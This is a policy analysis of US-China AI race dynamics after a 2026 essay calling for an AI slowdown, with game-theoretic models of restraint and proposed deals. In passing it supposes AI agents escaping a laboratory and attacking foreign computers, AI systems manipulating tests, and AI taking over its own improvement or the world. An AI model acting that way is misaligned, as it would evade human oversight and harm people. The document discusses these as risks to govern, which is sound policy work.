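Amodei thought that even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but the American lead is much shorter. In Raschka's data, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind in early December. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers carried on as before, the Americans would lose half a month of their lead every month. After six months the two sides would be level, and the Americans would have gained only three months for safety work. Unless Chinese developers change what they do, the time gained can never exceed the lead.

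If chip controls slowed Chinese developers by a quarter, American developers could also slow by a quarter and keep their three-month lead, measured in months of progress at full speed. They would gain three months for safety work every year. If they slowed by only a tenth, their lead would grow to about eight months within three years, but they would gain less than four months for safety over that time. Amodei wanted both more time for safety and a longer lead, but each month that the controls take from China can go towards only one of them.

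Chip controls also take years to have much effect, but Amodei's worst fear was 6 to 12 months away. The first year of any slowdown would therefore have to rely almost entirely on the existing lead. American companies may have a longer lead in models they have not released, which would let them slow down for longer.

### The replies

*‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed to the proposal by that Saturday night. Their agreement did not commit them to a particular speed. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported a voluntary slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had publicly opposed slowing down two days before the essay appeared.

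On Sunday, Trump played down the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". The same day, a *Global Times* editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook", "packed with containment provisions targeting China". On Monday, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together.

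The commerce ministry went further, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan points out that this treated a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy. Trump had just dismissed the essay's call to slow down, so that half was plainly not American policy. The other half was closer, since the government already restricted chip sales.

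The charge of containment is accurate about the second half of the proposal, in which Amodei openly called for slowing China down to widen the American lead, but it poorly describes the first half, which would have slowed American companies. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told *Global Times* that the two halves contradicted each other, because Amodei accepted that a global slowdown needed China's cooperation while calling for restrictions on China. Amodei could answer that the restrictions give American companies room to slow down until China agrees to slow down too, but that would not give China a reason to agree. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to frontier compute.

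The essay also met only part of what Chinese state television had asked for in August. Embedded evaluators would help prove that American rules bind American companies, although only Anthropic had committed to hosting them. But the essay combined security threats and technological competition in one plan, and the broadcaster had wanted them kept separate.

Some Western critics thought the plan would help China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. The critics and Beijing had seemingly opposite complaints because they made different assumptions about whether the chip controls would work. An American slowdown lets China catch up if the controls fail, but if they work, China falls further behind while the United States takes credit for restraint.

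### What the companies stood to gain

Anthropic was ahead of its American competitors, so a slowdown that kept everyone in place would have suited it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, had just had two profitable quarters and was beating OpenAI. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but does not want the industry to police itself. Chinese experts also pointed to Anthropic's commercial motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that cutting Chinese companies off from American models would protect Anthropic from cheap open-weight competitors.

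These interests don't show that Amodei was insincere, because a leading company has reason to ask for a slowdown whatever it believes about the danger. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators without waiting for anyone else is slightly better evidence of his sincerity, since it had a downside for the company, but Puel calls these first measures modest.

Even if OpenAI and xAI were behind, Altman and Elon Musk may have had reason to support a slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the laggard gains more than the leader from pacing that lets it catch up. Limits on the rate of progress might have helped trailing companies catch up inside the United States, even as the chip controls made it harder for China to do so. Altman and Musk may also have believed the warnings, or have seen little risk in endorsing a plan that the government was unlikely to enforce.

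Nvidia had different interests. It supplies chips to both sides of the race, so it would lose sales from either a slowdown or tighter controls on exports to China. Huang's opposition was therefore to be expected, and it is weak evidence of what the US government wanted.

Chinese companies had their own reasons to keep going. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published the day after Amodei's essay. Liu expected AI to match his specialised programming skills within a year. He kept working on it because he thought other companies' models would end his career even if he stopped. In Tan's model, too, holding back does nothing to reduce the harm, though the harm there is extinction rather than lost jobs.

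Liu also distrusted Anthropic, the likely winner, and did not want it to control the most advanced AI. He thought everyone should have that AI openly and cheaply. In terms of the earlier models, he expected the winner's advantage to be large because the winner would not share. Amodei's call for tighter restrictions would have confirmed this. Liu is one researcher and cannot speak for DeepSeek or the Chinese government, but his post went viral in China.

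### The summit and the autumn

Trump and Xi met in Washington less than two weeks after the essay. On 25 September the White House announced that they had agreed to a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they would also begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump's administration prefers to "artificial intelligence".

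*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) describes a visit with more pomp than substance. Besides the AI channel, the results included Chinese purchases of American coal, lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and two pandas for an American zoo. Xi said that AI must develop under human control. Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's announcement, so the first account of what the two sides had agreed on AI came only from the American side.

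An incident channel does not slow either country's AI development, but it could prevent a disaster. For example, one government could warn the other that AI agents had escaped from a laboratory and were attacking computers abroad. Without that warning, the other government might mistake the attack for a deliberate one.

At home, the White House signed the voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence with leading companies on 29 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits the accord with encouraging the industry to take steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. None of these measures limits how fast a company can improve its models.

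The American government's November rule on foreign data centres was one of the measures Amodei had asked for in the other half of his essay. Washington had several reasons for the rule, and the essay may have had nothing to do with it. But two months after the proposal, American policy had moved towards his restrictions on China and hardly at all towards his slowdown. The vague "minimum guardrails" that Trump and Xi agreed on in Shenzhen in November did not change this.

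Amodei's November essay concentrated on American law and proposed five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, and wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He praised the incident channel and again supported holding talks with China while keeping the export controls.

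On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. This broader forum includes both the United States and China, and Xi already uses much the same words about human control. Both countries could probably sign such a compact without slowing down, which makes it easier to agree on but less useful for restraining a race.

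### Which explanation fits?

This report has so far covered three explanations of why a laggard resists restraint: its payoffs in the formal models, its concern for status, and its belief that the limits are a form of containment. The table shows what to expect under each.

| What happened | Payoffs | Status | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amodei limited the slowdown to the American lead** | Expected of a worried leader | No clear expectation | Expected |
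| **Beijing attacked the chip measures** | Expected | Expected, with complaints about insulting language | Expected |
| **Beijing did not welcome a slower American pace** | Not expected | Expected | Expected |
| **Trump would not slow down and did not seek a joint pause** | Only the first part expected | Expected of a leader that wants to be first | Expected if the aim is to keep China behind |
| **Both agreed to an incident channel** | Expected, since it costs no speed | Expected after a state visit | Expected, since it holds nobody back |

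Most of the statements fit more than one explanation. Bessent argued that the United States cannot stop because China will not. This is the reasoning the prisoner's dilemma describes, but an official who simply wanted to stay ahead would say the same thing. Trump's statement "Whoever wins AI, wins" could mean that he expects the winner to take nearly everything, or that he enjoys being first. When the commerce ministry spoke of "hegemony", it could have been defending China's economy, its rank or its bargaining position.

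China's failure to welcome the American slowdown is more informative. A laggard that cared only about its payoffs should want the leader to slow down, and in Fudenberg and Koh's example it gains a good deal even if the leader waits only briefly. China could have welcomed the slowdown proposed in the essay and rejected the chip controls. Instead, *Global Times* treated concern for safety as a cover for containment, and none of the officials in these reports praised slower American development. This somewhat supports the other two explanations. But after Trump's response, China had little reason to expect a real slowdown, and praise from Beijing would have helped Americans who called the plan a gift to China.

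Trump's position also doesn't fit the models well. In Roussel and colleagues' version, a joint pause is the leader's best outcome however little it fears a catastrophe, which implies that Trump would have asked Xi for one. He may have believed that China would cheat, or that even an honest pause would let it catch up. Or he may have wanted the economic benefits of AI sooner, which that model leaves out. Amodei is closer to the model's alarmed leader, who will slow down alone while the lead is comfortable, but he wanted to restrain the laggard by other means instead of letting it catch up.

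Some evidence supports the status account. A letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argued that China was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The writer, a freelance policy adviser, cited a study in which negative descriptions of a rival made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat. On 25 September, Beijing agreed to something after a state visit. At the end of the visit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) described the relationship in the language of equals. Better treatment might explain the change, since the chip controls had stayed in place.

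But the request had also changed. Amodei wanted China to accept a widening gap, while Trump wanted a telephone line. China would probably have agreed to the line even without the ceremony. The official Chinese complaints in September were mostly about monopoly and containment, not Amodei's choice of words. The containment account therefore fits the replies best, partly because Amodei had stated that aim himself. It does not follow that Beijing would see a limit without chip controls as containment.

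Nobody offered China such a limit in September 2026. Amodei could not negotiate for the United States, and the president, who could, did not want to slow down. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He may well be right, but the events of that month did not test his claim.

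## What terms could make restraint acceptable to the side that is behind?

The side that is behind is most likely to accept terms that let it close part of the gap, or that provide continuing benefits it would lose by racing. Those terms also require the leader to give up the most, so only a limited range of agreements could suit both.

The first section's example of a race with one side ahead gives a rough idea of that range. In that example, first place is worth 12 and second place 2, racing lowers each side's payoff by 2, and the leader has an 80% chance of winning a joint race. The table shows what happens if an agreement changes the laggard's chance of winning.

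| Laggard's chance under the agreement | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff | Who would gain by racing alone at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20% (a freeze)** | 10 | 4 | Laggard |
| **28%** | 9.2 | 4.8 | Both |
| **35%** | 8.5 | 5.5 | Leader |
| **50% (full catch-up)** | 7 | 7 | Leader |
| **No agreement (joint race)** | 8 | 2 | |

Both sides prefer an agreement to a joint race as long as the laggard's chance stays below 40%. But anywhere in that range, at least one side would do better by racing while the other held back, so the agreement needs inspections or penalties. If racing reduced each side's payoff by 2.5 instead of 2, an agreement that gave the laggard a 25% to 31% chance would hold at first without inspections or penalties, but the laggard would have more to gain by cheating once it had moved closer to the leader.

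### A common ceiling with room to catch up

A common ceiling removes the leader's advantage. In the example, a leader prefers a ceiling that ends in equality to a joint race only if its chance of winning that race is below 70%, or below 80% if racing reduces each side's payoff by 3. This proposal therefore suits a small gap. The United States leads by only about three months in models but by about two years in total compute, so a ceiling on total compute would be harder for it to accept. The leader might leave the agreement before the ceiling began to constrain it, and either side might race in secret once they were level.

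Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests negotiating when to slow AI development instead of a permanent limit on its pace. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, certain kinds of development would slow or stop.

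The leader would probably see these signs in its own laboratories first, so the laggard could catch up while the leader stopped. Neither side would have to give up anything immediately on signing, which makes this proposal easier to accept than a fixed ceiling. But the leader would have a strong reason to dispute the evidence when its turn came to stop.

### Agreed ratios

A fixed ratio would guarantee the laggard an amount of compute equal to a set fraction of the leader's. Suppose the United States has 72 units and China 10, and they agree on five to one. China could then grow to 14.4 units while the United States stayed at 72. If both later grew 2.5-fold, they would have 180 and 36, and the difference would have risen from 57.6 units to 144. A fixed ratio therefore keeps the laggard in second place but stops it from falling further behind in relative terms.

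AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* is the closest existing proposal. It recommends that Washington aim for a fixed advantage in compute instead of the largest possible one, by tying the quality of exported chips to the performance of China's own. This would give China more chips than a ban would, but Washington could change the formula whenever it liked, whereas changing a negotiated ratio would need both governments' consent.

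An agreed ratio between the two sides can work across a large gap if the laggard feels safe in second place, as China might because of its nuclear weapons. Improvements that the ratio does not count, such as better training methods, could undermine it, as could the kind of domestic resentment that helped end Japan's naval treaties. To reduce that resentment, the two sides could schedule a move from 7:1 to 5:1, then 3:1, and eventually equality. The leader would give up its advantage in steps and could stop if the laggard cheated.

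### Technology in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops trying to build the most powerful systems. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy while checking that they are not building bombs.

In the model, two states accumulate knowledge in steps. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery has a small chance of being transformative AI, which ends the race and benefits the winner at the loser's expense in every later period. Under the deal, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts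 researching, the race resumes.

In one of their examples, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. If only the leader does research, the race therefore lasts about 25 periods on average. Winning is worth 1 per period and losing costs 4. The outcome depends on how many discoveries separate the two states:

- **One discovery:** the laggard refuses because it has a good chance of overtaking.
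- **Two discoveries:** both keep the deal.
- **Three or more:** the leader stops sharing because it would probably win a race anyway.

What Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect occurs when everyday AI advances are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep researching, and the stakes of the final breakthrough are high. If the harm from losing is only 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would never offer it. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal possible by giving the leader more reason to avoid a race.

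Restraint does not always require the gap to be in a middle range. If everyday advances are worth little, a side that is far behind gives up even without a deal. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader keeps sharing with such a side to stop it from causing them.

Paying the laggard to stop researching can fail where sharing technology with it works, because a laggard that stops researching falls further behind. Suppose the laggard would be too far behind to race once the gap reached five discoveries, so the leader would stop paying at that point. A laggard that expected this would start racing at a gap of four, so the leader would stop paying at three, and so on until neither side agreed to the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. Payments can still work if discoveries come slowly, because the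 laggard then expects to be paid for a long time.

The deal can also hold when monitoring is poor. In one version of the model, the laggard can research in secret, but it cannot use its discoveries openly, and an accident would reveal the research. The laggard is better off not cheating if transformative AI is far away or accidents do enough harm. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. This deal can collapse through bad luck, because the laggard may mistake a leader that has discovered nothing new for one that is cheating.

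The example cannot show whether a three-month lead is too small or too large, because nobody knows how many "discoveries" it represents. The deal also has two weaknesses when applied to the United States and China. First, China already gets many American methods a few months late through published research and copying, without promising anything in return, so the United States would have to protect its methods better before it could trade them. Second, the deal requires the laggard to let the leader reach transformative AI first, so China will probably refuse it if it refuses permanent second place.

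American critics also object to such terms, and in May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published an argument that Washington should reject any deal that trades advanced chips for Chinese safety commitments. Chips differ from the knowledge in Stafford and Trager's model, because a large delivery would immediately help the trailing side race.

The nuclear precedent is also mixed. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that states were more likely to pursue the bomb if they received civilian nuclear help, but less likely to start a weapons programme if they had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

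### Shared benefits without shared models

The leader could keep its best models to itself and share the benefits, such as medicines, profits or paid access over the internet. It would sacrifice much less this way than by sharing technology, and it would keep its full lead. The trailing side gets richer but becomes dependent, because the leader can switch off access or stop sending money.

Stafford and Trager's argument about payments also applies to sharing benefits, because the leader loses its reason to keep sharing as the gap grows. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* lists promises to share benefits among the ways the United States could reassure China, but describes binding commitments as probably infeasible for technical reasons.

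A country with no hope of winning the race could want little more than a share of AI's benefits. It also can't threaten the leader, so it would have to rely on goodwill, competition between suppliers or a fund controlled by an outside body. Benefit sharing is therefore a better offer to countries like Togo than to China, but it could supplement another agreement with China because it would make second place less bad.

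### One laboratory for both countries

A joint laboratory would try to get the United States and China to the most advanced AI at the same time. Goldstein and Salib (2025) proposed one in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. It would have an American and a Chinese chief executive, and the two governments would share control equally and take equal shares of the profits through taxes. A month later, in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they added that it should merge two leading companies, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek. The laboratory would build one base model and adapt it separately for each country.

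Proponents of a joint laboratory prefer it to disarmament because advanced AI would also cure diseases and create wealth, so giving it up would be a far greater loss than giving up missiles. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the two countries could in principle exchange their best ones, but either could secretly keep a better model and hand over an inferior one. If the joint laboratory stayed ahead of every other developer, each country would know it had the best AI available. Inspectors would only need to watch the few developers that might overtake the laboratory.

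The case for restraint is strongest when the countries are nearly level. Goldstein and Salib compare the race to a ten-mile run in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might reasonably race, but two runners at the starting line should call it off. In the first section's examples, equal rivals would both gain from an arrangement that gave them equal chances, but a leader with an 80% chance would refuse it.

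The leader would also have to share hardware. Goldstein and Salib want the United States and China to split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally. If the United States had 72 units of compute and China had 10, splitting all of it equally would move 31 units to China, or 43% of the American total. The real transfer would be smaller because some chips train models instead of running them, and the countries could direct new chips to China first. It would still be a huge concession from the US government, which restricts China's access to rented chips abroad.

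Joint research has some precedent. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate? (2025)* notes that a team at Microsoft's Asian research laboratory introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a major advance in training AI systems. But an American company ran that laboratory, and neither government expected its work to decide the balance of power. Researchers who left a joint frontier laboratory would take its methods home, so either country could break away without falling far behind. The United States would be the more tempted of the two if it still had much more compute.

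### Throttling for pacing

By October 2026, Goldstein and Salib were recommending pressure in a *Lawfare* article on an AI deal with China. They start from the view that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, and conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. Their subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, can be read as an exchange in which the United States gives up throttling and both countries slow down.

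The threat makes refusal worse for China. In the example, a laggard gets 4 from a freeze and 5 from racing while the leader slows, so a penalty worth more than 1 would remove its reason to cheat. A penalty could also make a joint race, which is worth only 2 to the laggard, so unattractive that the laggard would accept almost any terms. But if the premise about second place is right, China will not accept a freeze, so the United States would have to combine the threat with an offer that lets China catch up.

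Chip restrictions hurt China's AI companies directly and cost the United States relatively little, so China would believe a threat to impose them. But the United States has already imposed most of them, so its leverage comes mainly from a credible promise to lift them.

A wider trade cutoff would give Washington more to threaten China with, but Washington would be less willing to carry it out. *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026) warns that a sharp decoupling would cost the US economy more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years. China would also retaliate, as it did with the restrictions on critical minerals described in *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026). By the end of 2025, the Trump administration was avoiding new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage for fear of upsetting the trade truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition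 Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). China may reasonably doubt that the same administration would start a trade war over AI training runs.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, predicts that American policy will settle somewhere between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them strictly. Such a policy would fit this proposal poorly, because the proposal needs the United States to enforce the controls firmly while China refuses and lift them promptly once China agrees.

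The main objection to threatening to slow China down is that the threat would confirm China's belief that safety talks are a form of containment. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues that the two governments should keep the talks separate from their economic contest and that existential risks "can't become bargaining chips". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that mostly American sources created the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence, and warns that China may feel compelled to race if that story takes hold. A threat to slow China down could have the same effect.

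By contrast, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that China has little willingness to make and keep strong safety commitments. If that is right, keeping the talks friendly and separate would achieve little except further talks.

The objection is serious but not decisive. Chinese officials already describe the chip controls as containment, so a further threat would change their minds less than a first one would have. Washington could also make its purpose easier to judge by publishing the conditions for lifting the restrictions. If they ended once inspectors confirmed that both countries were pacing, even if China had caught up, China would have evidence that they were not meant to keep it behind. But current American policy is to preserve a lead, so the restrictions seem more likely to last as long as China might catch up, and in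 that case the charge of containment would be accurate.

### Should the laggard stop first?

*Pause from Behind / Losing Heroically*, an online essay, argues that a state certain to lose the race to superintelligence should stop and let the leader see that it has stopped. The leader, no longer in danger of losing, can then use the time to make its own AI safer. The trailing state would lose either way, but stopping lowers the risk that an AI system takes over.

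The argument requires four things to be true of the laggard:

1. It cannot catch up at current speeds.
2. The leader will not slow down enough on its own for the laggard to overtake it.
3. The laggard would rather lose to the leader than have an AI system take over.
4. The first state to reach a certain level will control the world, so a slightly weaker system would be worthless.

The leader should then pause if it would know when the trailing power resumed, would still win if both resumed, and could not lose its lead to a new method during the pause.

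If the laggard has no chance of winning, it loses nothing by stopping, so stopping can be worthwhile even if the leader probably won't respond. Suppose the laggard sees a 30% chance that the leader will pause in response, and thinks that pause would reduce the risk of takeover by 10 percentage points. Stopping then lowers the risk by 3 points on average.

Something similar can work under weaker conditions. In the first section's example, the laggard has a 20% chance of winning and still gets something for coming second. If the laggard stops first, the leader's best response is to stop too, because stopping is worth 10 to the leader and racing on is worth 9.4. The laggard then gets 4, twice what it gets if both race. But if the leader keeps racing, the laggard gets only 0.6, so it should stop first only if it thinks the leader is at least 41% likely to follow.

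China has several reasons to reject this. It is only a few months behind in models, so it can reasonably hope to win. A second-best system could also be very useful for defence or the economy, especially if a nuclear deterrent limits what the winner can do. Some Chinese leaders may consider American domination almost as bad as an AI takeover. The United States has also given China little reason to expect it would stop in return, since Trump rejected even a slowdown that American companies had proposed.

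The essay's author has since mostly abandoned the argument, partly because a short pause no longer seemed long enough to make superintelligence safe. The strategy also becomes more attractive to the trailing side as its position worsens, so a leader that wanted to encourage its use might race harder or cripple its rival. The author warned against making the world more dangerous in this way.

### Equal form, shared authorship and inspections

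If status explains part of China's refusal, the two governments should have the same legal duties, write the rules together and inspect each other. These terms would not change the capability gap, so they could accompany any of the other proposals.

Writing the rules jointly also protects China's material interests. In September 2026 the Chinese commentator Li Yuhua called the proposed slowdown a "Hongmen banquet", after a feast in Chinese history at which the host's side plotted to kill the guest. Li warned that if a joint slowdown relied on testing models and monitoring compute, existing American industry standards might become the international rules and limit China's room to catch up. China would have less reason to fear this if its own scientists helped write the tests. They are able to do so. The Carnegie Endowment's article reports that Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks gave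 results that an Anthropic co-founder considered similar to Anthropic's.

Weaker states got better terms in the Non-Proliferation Treaty by helping to write it, but they did not get equal status or equal inspections. According to Stafford and Trager, the terms that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on by the end of 1966 dealt only with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The duty to share peaceful nuclear technology, and a rule that inspections must not hamper economic development, came later because other countries demanded something in return.

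Inspections of both countries would be a bigger concession for the leader than equal wording. American companies would have to show some of their most valuable facilities to Chinese inspectors, who might learn their methods while counting chips. Using inspectors from other countries could reduce this risk. China might also find equal inspections hard to accept, because it would have to reveal its smuggled chips and secret projects.

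Even the choice of precedent could matter. Li notes that Amodei compared limits on frontier AI to the US–Soviet arms talks. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026) gives a first-hand account of a meeting in Beijing where a Chinese participant answered a similar comparison with "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark is not evidence of official policy, but American negotiators would be wise not to model the agreement openly on treaties whose weaker party later collapsed.

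### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Gap it can bear | Cost to the leader | Risk of later breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Common ceiling** | Small, unless both greatly fear a race | Its lead | High once the two are level, without fast detection |
| **Agreed ratio** | Large, if second place is safe | Some of its lead, or all of it if the ratio moves to equality | Medium: better methods can get around it, and the laggard may resent it |
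| **Technology for restraint** | Sometimes neither very small nor very large | Older discoveries, but not first place | Medium: the laggard can resume the race, which also keeps the leader honest |
| **Shared benefits only** | Large, mainly for countries that cannot win | Money and access | High: the leader can stop sharing as its lead grows |
| **Joint laboratory** | Small | Its lead, shared control and much of its compute | High if either country runs a better laboratory in secret |
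| **Throttling for pacing** | Depends on the pacing terms | Lost trade, retaliation, then the controls it lifts | High if China expects the controls to stay or return |
| **Laggard pauses first** | Large | Time, but not its lead | Low for a hopeless laggard, high for a close one |
| **Equal form and inspections** | Any, but only alongside other terms | Some prestige and secrecy | Lower than without them, because both sides can see more |
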